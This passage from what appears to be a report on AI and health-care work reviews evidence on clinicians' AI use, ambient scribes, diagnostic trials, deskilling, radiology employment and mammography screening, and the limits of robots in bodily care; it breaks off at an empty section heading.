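Exposure also matters more for workers who would struggle to find another job. Researchers at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, and the Brookings Institution examined both exposure and workers' prospects of finding other work, in a study summarised in Advisory Board's *The jobs most (and least) vulnerable to AI*. They found that 37.1 million Americans work in the most exposed jobs, but about 26.5 million of them have better than average prospects of moving to other work. Clerical workers had the highest exposure and the poorest prospects. In health care, the researchers found medical secretaries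 more vulnerable than nurses, physicians and aides.

### Who uses AI for health work

In *Evaluating User Interactions and Adoption Patterns of Generative AI in Health Care*, Alain, Crick and colleagues (2025) analysed more than four million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 2024 and January 2025. Anthropic had already matched each conversation to an O*NET task, but such records can't show who is doing the work. Tasks of health practitioners and technicians accounted for 2.58% of the conversations and tasks of health support workers for 0.27%, compared with 37% for computing tasks.

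Alain and colleagues also counted how many of each occupation's listed tasks people brought to Claude at all. The count was 13 of 20 for medical records technicians, who include coders, 6 of 19 for general internists, 8 of 29 for radiologists, and 7 of 27 for acute care nurses. Even rare tasks count, so these figures measure the variety of uses rather than how much use there is.

The data don't show whether a user was a professional or a patient. A dietitian drafting a leaflet and a diabetic planning dinner would both count as dietetics. Dietitians' tasks made up the largest share of the health conversations, at 6.6%, followed by nurse practitioners' at 5.6%. Half of nurse midwives' tasks appeared in the conversations, and many of those questions probably came from pregnant women. The matching of conversations to tasks was also imperfect, with 86% matched correctly in a hand check of 150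 examples.

The effect on employment depends on who is asking the questions. If nurses are asking, AI is helping them. If patients are asking, AI may be replacing some calls to nurses, or answering questions that patients would not have asked a nurse.

Alain and colleagues found 7 of paediatricians' 16 tasks in Claude conversations, but Mouchel and colleagues give paediatricians an adjusted exposure score of only 0.05. They explain that people often use AI for drafting that is a small part of a task and not the slowest part. For instance, a doctor might have Claude write advice on a child's fever and still spend nearly all of the visit with the child.

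In *Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of AI in Clinical Practice*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,235 staff at two large American health systems. Among those who answered the question, 10.6% used language models at work every day, and 65% used them less than once a month or rarely. Daily use was more common among physicians (25%) than among other staff (8%). Physicians were most excited about automated notes, and other staff about scheduling.

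The survey appeared in September 2026, but respondents answered it between September 2024 and February 2025, so the results probably understate current use. Chen and colleagues recruited through overlapping email lists and couldn't calculate a response rate. They also grouped nurses with administrators, which hides the difference between the two groups that the exposure scores would predict.

Authorising drug refills shows why clinicians may not use a model for work it could speed up. The task is fully exposed, but Anthropic hadn't observed Claude doing it. Somebody has to open the patient's record, check the dose and the last blood test, look for interactions with other drugs, approve the request and send it to a pharmacy. A model can do the reading and checking if it has the record, but approving the refill and sending it depend on the law and the clinic's software.

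### How much time AI note-taking saves

Clinics have adopted language models more readily for writing notes than for any other task. Software called an ambient scribe transcribes the conversation during a visit and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to neither. One product cut the time spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group, or about half a minute on a five-minute note. The other made no clear difference. Physicians used the scribes in only about 30% of their visits, so the average partly reflects visits without one.

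A much larger programme saved about as little time per visit. Tierney, Gayre and colleagues (2025) reported in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* that doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California saved nearly 15,800 hours over 2.5 million uses, or less than 25 seconds a visit.

Some clinicians save more time with an ambient scribe. *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* (Duggan, Gervase and colleagues, 2025) followed 46 clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania. Their time on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes per appointment, and their work on records outside clinic hours fell from about 51 to 35 minutes a day. The study had no control group, and people who agree to try a scribe may be the ones who benefit most from it.

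Clinics could use the saved time for longer visits, more visits or less evening work. Rotenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with about 6,800 who didn't, at several American academic centres. Adopters spent about 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and saw about half a patient more each week. At that rate, a doctor with 40 scheduled hours a week would save 80 minutes, and the extra half visit would take 15 of those minutes if a full visit lasts half an hour. Most of the saved time therefore didn't go to extra visits, and the Pennsylvania figures suggest that a good part of it went to reducing evening work.

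The savings are far smaller than in the earlier O-ring example, in which software took over all of a doctor's notes and freed two hours a day. If the doctor gained only 16 minutes and spread them over the three other tasks, output would rise by about 14% under the same formula, compared with 137% in that example. Doctors still have to read the drafts, and they still spend time in the record on orders and messages, which the scribe doesn't handle. AI scribes that save this little time give a clinic little reason to employ fewer doctors. They are a greater threat to medical transcriptionists and human scribes, whose whole job is the work the software does.

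### Diagnosis from written records

Language models do much better at diagnosis than one might expect from these modest savings. The best-known comparison with physicians is *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, first published in 2024), by a team led from Harvard and its teaching hospital Beth Israel Deaconess. The team later added a test on real emergency patients. The study used OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

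The emergency test used the records of 76 patients at three moments: arrival, the first assessment by a doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and two experienced physicians each listed likely diagnoses from the same text. Other physicians then scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of patients for whom a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

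| Moment | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67% | 55% | 50% |
| First assessment | 72% | 62% | 53% |
| Admission | 82% | 79% | 70% |

The model did best at every stage, but its lead over the better physician shrank from nine patients at arrival to two at admission. With only 76 patients, a lead of two could easily be chance. The lead at arrival is more interesting, because that is when doctors know least and a missed diagnosis can do the most harm.

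In another part of the study, the model read five written cases and answered questions about what to do next, such as which tests to order. It scored more than twice as high as physicians had, even those who had GPT-4 to help. Models have improved considerably since o1, so these results probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do from a written record.

But the written records the model read were themselves the product of medical work. A nurse had measured the patient's blood pressure and asked why they had come, and a doctor had later pressed on the abdomen and decided which findings to write down. If the nurse had missed a symptom, it would not have reached the model. All the patients were ill enough to be admitted, so the test left out the many people an emergency department can safely send home. Nobody acted on the model's answers, so the study can't show whether using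 them would have helped patients recover sooner.

### Advice to real people

Getting information from people can be harder than interpreting it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

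The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, and did no better than the control group on either question. Users left out important details and sometimes ignored correct suggestions. The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and the models date from 2024, but the gap of 60 percentage points arose almost entirely in the conversation between user and model. Drawing out missing details is part of the work of a medical secretary or nurse who knows what to ask next.

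Newer systems can ask the questions themselves. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI in an ambulatory primary care clinic* (2026), Google and Beth Israel Deaconess had 100 real patients chat by text with AMIE, Google's medical system, before an appointment. Doctors watched every conversation live and never had to stop one for safety. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, judged from records eight weeks later, for 90% of the patients.

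Other doctors compared AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the patients' own doctors, without knowing which were which, and rated their overall quality as similar. The human doctors' plans were more practical and better value for money. Those doctors had also examined the patients, which AMIE could not do. The study had no control group and was too small to detect rare but dangerous mistakes. But it shows that a language model can take a useful history from an ordinary patient, which weakens the idea that only a person can do this part of a primary care doctor's job.

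The largest test in working clinics took place in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI on the study. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

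That is strong evidence that a language model can improve ordinary care. But the reviewers judged written records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write better ones, which could account for some of the improvement. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report still feeling unwell afterwards. Many of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have less training than physicians, so the gain might be smaller in a clinic staffed by experienced doctors. The tool left every decision to the clinician, so the study tested augmentation rather than automation.

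The best evidence on psychotherapy comes from *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder access to a chatbot called Therabot, and put 104 others on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among the depressed people who used Therabot, much more than in the waiting group. Staff checked the chatbot's messages and stepped in when necessary.

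The trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list rather than with a therapist, which is an easier test to pass. But for the many people who can't get therapy, a waiting list is the realistic alternative. A chatbot might begin by serving them, without taking clients from therapists. How therapists fare after that depends on whether people who can afford a human therapist still choose one.

### Whether a doctor improves on the AI's answer

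So far, trials on written cases mostly suggest that a doctor working with AI does not diagnose better than AI alone. If one did, hospitals would have a medical reason to keep doctors involved in diagnosis.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians up to six cases each. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, but having GPT-4 barely helped them. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, had 20 clinicians work through 302 difficult published cases. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried a more careful arrangement with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each gave an opinion and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

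| Trial and measure | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, right answer among ten | 44% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues, accuracy | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

Doctors scored higher with AI than without it in all three trials, though the difference in the first was small enough to be chance. AI alone scored highest each time, so none of the trials showed that doctors made it more accurate. In the third trial, AI's lead over doctors using it could also have been chance, so a better way of working together may remove most of that gap.

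A little arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Suppose the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a doctor who reviews its answers corrects a third of its ten mistakes, or about 3.3 cases. If the doctor also overrules more than about one in 27 of the 90 correct answers, the review lowers overall accuracy. As the AI improves, the doctor has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers to overrule by mistake.

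*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found the same pattern outside medicine. Across the 106 experiments it pooled, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

Results on treatment decisions look a little more favourable to doctors. In a second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without, took about two minutes longer per case, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. The later o1 result on the same kind of case suggests that newer models have since overtaken doctors.

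All of these trials gave the doctor and the AI the same finished description of the patient. In a clinic, the doctor can also notice a limp, ask a spouse what happened, or see the patient again a few days later. The argument for keeping a person in diagnosis therefore rests more on collecting information and following up than on choosing the most likely disease from a written description. This may not protect doctors in particular, because a nurse practitioner could examine the patient and leave the interpretation to software, much as Autor and Thompson expect.

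### Whether clinicians lose skill

Even a doctor whose only job is to catch an AI's mistakes must be able to recognise them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all trained in the use of AI. Everyone could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians were free to reject the bad advice but often didn't, and they scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group given sound advice.

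That is over-reliance in the moment, but skill may also fade over months. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 procedures done without the software. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of those done before it was introduced and 22.4% of those done after.

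The 19 doctors were experienced and had already learned the skill. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also tested software that reads images, and a doctor who stops scanning the edges of a screen may not be losing the same kind of skill as one who stops thinking through a list of diagnoses. Researchers have much less evidence on long-term use of language models, which few clinicians relied on daily before 2025.

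If the Polish result holds for diagnosis in general, a hospital that depends on doctors to check its software will need to keep them in practice, perhaps by having them work through some cases unaided. That takes time and reduces the saving from AI. Junior doctors are a harder problem because they still have to acquire the skill. A hospital could let them write their own notes and commit to a diagnosis before they see the software's, but it would be paying for work that the software had already done faster.

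## What happened to radiologists after AI learned to read scans

Radiology offers the longest record of what happens to an occupation once AI gets good at its central task. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He now expects radiologists to work with AI and get more done.

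### Jobs, pay and products since 2016

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiologist jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Penn GRASP's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects radiology employment will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

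Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure for average pay, $520,000, which is probably from the previous year, since a 9% rise would take it to about $567,000. The $520,000 is 48% more than in 2015, while consumer prices rose by about a third, so radiologists' real pay went up by roughly a tenth. Hospitals also offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, the opposite of what Hinton had advised.

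By the end of 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authorised 1,451 devices that use AI, 1,104 of them for radiology, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs. The FDA's list had 1,614 entries by September 2026. But authorisation is poor evidence of benefit. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found studies of outcomes such as death or readmission for only three devices.

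About 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a student news site at the City University of New York. Most were still working without regular help from AI nine years after Hinton's forecast, so we can't use their job figures to learn what happens when AI does most of the reading.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

A radiologist looking at a chest scan checks the lungs, heart, bones and everything else in view. Most AI products look for one thing in one kind of image. Mousa reports that products for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of the total but cover only a minority of American scans. The FDA's authorisations state what each product does, which is good direct evidence for this explanation. The products' narrow scope also helps explain why many tools save no time. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in *Can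 AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which of its findings are real.

Products are getting broader, however. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a DeepHealth tool that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The company built it on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many purposes. The tool aids detection, but a radiologist still has to read the X-ray.

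Software can also do worse in a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Mousa reports drops in performance of up to 20 percentage points, and one radiologist described a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding. Of the products whose makers reported in 2024 how many sites had tested them, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. An early kind of mammogram software did well in trials, but seven American clinics that adopted it around 2000 did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer.

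Good test results may not carry over to a clinic. But nobody has shown that hospitals would have employed fewer radiologists if the software had performed better there. A hospital can also test a product on its own scans before relying on it.

Herpfer thinks the better explanation is that radiologists have many other tasks and will spend more time on them if AI speeds up the reading. A 2012 study of radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and more than that supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. But the study is old and covered only hospital staff. A reader of Mousa's essay pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans.

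Hands-on work has also become less common among radiologists. In interventional radiology, doctors use scans to guide needles and other instruments. The share of radiologists who did no work related to it rose from a third in 2008 to half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Other tasks may have protected some radiologists, but nobody seems to have measured whether radiologists who use AI spend more time on those tasks.

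The evidence on rising demand is stronger. Radiology caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If the number of radiologists grew steadily over the decade, it rose by about 7% in that time, so the average radiologist handled about 17% more work. Older people have at least twice as many scans as everyone else, and their numbers are growing. Emergency doctors also order scans because a scan takes less of their time than a full examination and protects them if a patient sues.

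It is less clear how much of this growth AI caused. Quiroz-Gutierrez partly credits AI with making scans cheaper and faster, but an ageing population with wider insurance coverage would have needed more scans anyway. The switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s is better evidence that faster reading can create more work. Radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans within a year of the switch. Americans with insurance had 60% more imaging per person in 2008 than in 2000, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Scanners also became faster in those years, so digital reading was not the only cause of the increase in imaging.

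Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. This rule keeps a radiologist involved however good the software is, but its effect on employment is hard to measure while so few products could read scans alone. The number of radiologists probably grew mainly because demand rose, and AI probably replaced so little of their work mainly because the products were narrow and the payment rules required a doctor.

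### The Swedish screening trial

Breast screening is where AI has come closest to taking over the reading of scans. The best evidence is from MASAI, a Swedish trial that enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned each to one of two ways of reading her mammogram (breast X-ray). In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Swedish screening.

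In the other group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. If one mammogram in ten scores 10, 1,000 women need 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44.2%, according to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

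*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
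| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women with cancer whom screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the likely range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse.

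AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may have made treatment easier for some women, while others may have had slow-growing cancers that would never have harmed them. The figures don't show how many women were in each group. With AI support, radiologists can do a little over half the usual reading with no sign that patients are worse off, which is a much better result than early mammogram software achieved.

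The trial used an older version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers screening had found, up from 87.1%. But both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so the newer one was no better at detecting cancers radiologists had missed.

A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared combinations of readers on the same women's mammograms. One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse under the study's criteria. The AI-alone result is the best evidence for letting software read some scans by itself.

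### How reading can fall without job losses

The reduction in reading work in MASAI depends on Sweden's practice of having two radiologists read each mammogram. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads it, so hospitals there have no second reading to remove. Mammograms are also only part of what radiologists read.

Suppose, though, that AI cut the time needed to read every kind of scan by 44%. The table compares a hospital radiologist, who spends 36% of the day reading scans, with a remote one, who is assumed to spend 90%. All other work is assumed to grow in proportion to the number of scans.

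| | Hospital radiologists | Remote radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists needed for the same number of scans | 84% of before | 60% |
| Radiologists needed for 25% more scans | 105% | 75% |
| Growth in scans needed to keep all the jobs | 19% | 66% |

If the number of scans rose by 25%, about as much as caseloads have grown since 2018, the hospital would need slightly more radiologists than before, even with AI doing nearly half of the reading. The remote company could do without a quarter of its staff. Radiologists at both have the same licence and use the same software, so an average for the whole occupation could hide large job losses among those who only read scans.

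### Why advice from AI doesn't always help

In the trials on written cases, doctors using AI did no better than AI alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how AI advice affects people who read images. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 patients, varying whether the radiologists saw an AI system's estimates of how likely each abnormality was and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for a correct answer.

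The AI system had seen only the X-rays, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its estimates, they moved their own about 18% closer to them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took 4% longer. Access to clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%. Radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI system lacked, and an ideal combination of radiologist and AI system would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

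Agarwal and colleagues explain the failure with a model of how people combine evidence. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

final log-odds = b × evidence from AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's evidence, counting only what the AI added to their own reading. The radiologists gave the AI a weight of about 0.26 and themselves about 0.88, so they greatly underweighted the AI's evidence.

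That mistake alone would have made AI less helpful but never harmful. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 30%. The software puts it at 40%, based largely on the same shadow, and the radiologist takes this as fresh evidence and becomes more worried. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, while a correct calculation would have lowered them. AI advice helped when the software gave a very low chance of disease and did harm when its estimate was in the middle range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

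A hospital could avoid the problem by giving each case either to AI or to a radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best division for one common abnormality, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 a patient. If missing a diagnosis cost less than $100, AI should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should decide about half, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) likewise found, in a later fact-checking experiment, that AI should decide the cases it was confident about, and that showing people its predictions on the others added almost nothing.

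These results weaken the common claim that a radiologist with AI will always be better than AI alone. But the AI system dates from 2019. The radiologists also had only a short training session with it and never learned which of its answers were right, so they might have used it better with practice.

In ordinary hospital work, radiologists change how they use AI over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at one American hospital system as they read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year of use and 12% by the second. They may have learned when to trust the software or started checking it less carefully, and the study does not yet establish which. Some still rejected half of its findings after years of use, while others accepted nearly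 all.

### Whether the shortage hides displacement

Employment can stay steady while AI does work that a hospital would otherwise have hired someone to do. For example, a hospital might need twelve radiologists but be able to find only ten. If it buys software that cuts the work by 15%, it will need only about ten, so it will keep all its radiologists but no longer have two vacancies to fill. If the next version cuts the work by another 15%, the hospital will have more radiologists than it needs.

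The market-research firm MedScout found that hospitals are buying AI because they are short of radiologists, not to replace them (Imaging Technology News, *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, 2026). This fits the first stage of this example and the view that radiologists' jobs are safe equally well. While the shortage lasts, a fall in unfilled jobs would give earlier warning of replacement than a fall in employment. The 7,469 advertised jobs suggest that AI hasn't yet ended the shortage.

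The study of lung scans gives a hint of what displacement might look like. The number of these scans rose by 16%, but the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading them in a typical month. The hospital system may simply have given the scans to specialists, and ten scans a month is a tiny part of a radiologist's job. Still, fewer radiologists did the work, and patients' death rates did not rise.

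Newer software also does more of the job. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) says some systems can now produce a preliminary interpretation of a scan, and Mousa mentions products that draft structured reports. Rad AI sells software that writes a report's conclusions, which its co-founder says saves radiologists nearly an hour a shift. New "AI-native" radiology practices claim to have made their radiologists more efficient, according to WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026). These are mostly companies' claims about their own products, but software that drafts reports could save time on every scan, which a detector for one disease cannot.

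Some hospital leaders want to go further. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if regulations allowed it. AI would read mammograms first, and radiologists would check only those it flagged as abnormal. David Lubarsky, who heads another hospital network, said that when his network's software clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*.

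That figure is less impressive than it sounds because few women who are screened have cancer. In MASAI's control group, about 68 women in 10,000 had cancer, whether or not screening found it, so software that cleared everyone would have been wrong about only those 68. Two radiologists reading every mammogram still missed about 18 cancers per 10,000 women. Lubarsky's much lower number may be due to shorter follow-up or lower-risk women.

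Radiologists objected strongly. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reading would immediately cause injuries and deaths, and the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health services called Katz's suggestion unrealistic, as AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports. ScreenTrustCAD suggests Suhail's prediction is too strong for mammograms, but it doesn't support reading every kind of scan without a doctor. Both sides also have money at stake, since hospital executives want to cut costs and radiologists want to keep their work.

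Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for Rad AI, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* that AI isn't ready to work alone, and that replacing radiologists would save little because their salaries make up less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. But Seth also thinks it "highly likely" that AI will eventually be able to interpret scans without a doctor.

### Radiologists and the other test occupations

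Hinton's mistake was to infer how many people hospitals would employ directly from what software could do. Anyone who uses an exposure score the same way risks repeating it. A 2019 system beats most radiologists at reading chest X-rays, which is roughly what he predicted, at least for that task, but hospitals are still short of radiologists. Evidently, more than ten years can pass between a machine becoming capable and employment changing.

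Primary care physicians have the most in common with radiologists. They also have a licence, several kinds of work and more patients than they can easily see, so the same combination could protect their jobs for a while. Medical coders have much less in common with radiologists. Doctors order more scans when scans become faster, but cheaper coding does not increase demand for billing codes.

Radiologists' pay is an even poorer guide to other occupations. Radiologists train for five or six years after medical school, so their numbers can't grow quickly when hospitals compete to hire them. Home health aides need only a few weeks of training, so a similar rise in demand might bring in more aides and raise pay less.

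How people enter radiology may also change before the job itself does. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, shares Catalini and colleagues' worry that beginners will lose the routine work they learn from. Jones also reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists, who position patients and take the images, than expected for a labour market of its size. Software that reads scans faster doesn't fill those jobs, and it may increase the need for technologists if doctors order more scans.

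Radiologists also had the advantage that AI reached their work one small piece at a time, because for most of the decade a company needed a new product for nearly every disease and type of scan. Other workers may not get that advantage. A language model that can read a doctor's notes can also code them, answer a patient's message and write to the insurer, and a clinic can start using it for all of these at once.

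## Whether robots can take over bodily care

Even if a language model did all of a clinic's reading and writing, patients would still need help getting out of bed. Automating the physical side of an aide's or a nurse's work requires a machine that can safely handle a patient's body.

### What bodily care demands of a machine

An aide who helps a frail man from his bed to a wheelchair carries a changing share of his weight. If he pushes himself up and then his knees buckle, the aide feels it and shifts to hold him. Many factory robots move an arm to a set position and push harder if something is in the way. A robot that lifts people must also control its force, sense where it is touching them and adjust within a fraction of a second.

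Skin is slippery during bathing, and the aide often steadies the person with one hand while washing with the other. People who can't move in bed need to be turned regularly to prevent bed sores, and old skin tears easily if a hand drags across it. Toileting involves handling soft clothes, pads and paper in places the aide can barely see.

Drawing blood is probably easier to automate, because the arm can rest in a holder while the machine locates a single vein. In a trial published in 2020, researchers at Rutgers University tested an automatic device on 31 volunteers. It succeeded 87% of the time overall and 97% on the 25 people whose veins were easy to find. It was less reliable on the other six, and patients with difficult veins are the ones who most need a skilled nurse.

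Bodily care is harder to automate in private homes than in nursing homes. A nursing home can buy the same bed and shower chair for every room, but an aide who visits five clients works in five different bathrooms, some with loose rugs or a dog.

Care also leaves little room for mistakes. The table assumes that a bath has ten steps, such as testing the water and lowering the person into the tub, and that each step is equally likely to go right.

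| Success rate of each step | Baths in which something goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 96% | 1 in 3 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 1,000 |

Many of these mistakes would be harmless, such as a dropped sponge, but some would be falls. A company would need to run about 3,000 test baths in a row without a fall to be 95% confident that the true rate of falls is below one in 1,000 baths.

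### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers could play draughts as well as an adult, but that programmers could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because animals have been evolving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people see and move without knowing how they do it. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and feels difficult, but programmers find it easier to reproduce.

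Moravec's paradox supports the view that the jobs that last will be those made up of tasks AI cannot do. It also resembles Autor, Levy and Murnane's argument that programmers struggle to automate work whose rules people can't state. For example, few aides could write down how firmly to hold a patient's wet arm.

Robots no longer need anyone to write down how to do a task. A person steers the robot through the task hundreds of times by remote control, and a model learns from the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of a set of household tests says he had expected turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras.

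General language models can now control robots too, usually by writing code for them. In September 2026, an OpenAI employee gave the company's GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by its fifth attempt the model had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, says in Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* that language "is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) seems to contradict this, since it ranks language models first and second among all systems for controlling robots. But Brooks may be partly right, because Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly and do much better when they supervise an already trained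 controller. The controller handles balance and movement, the skills Moravec had in mind.

### What robots can do in late 2026

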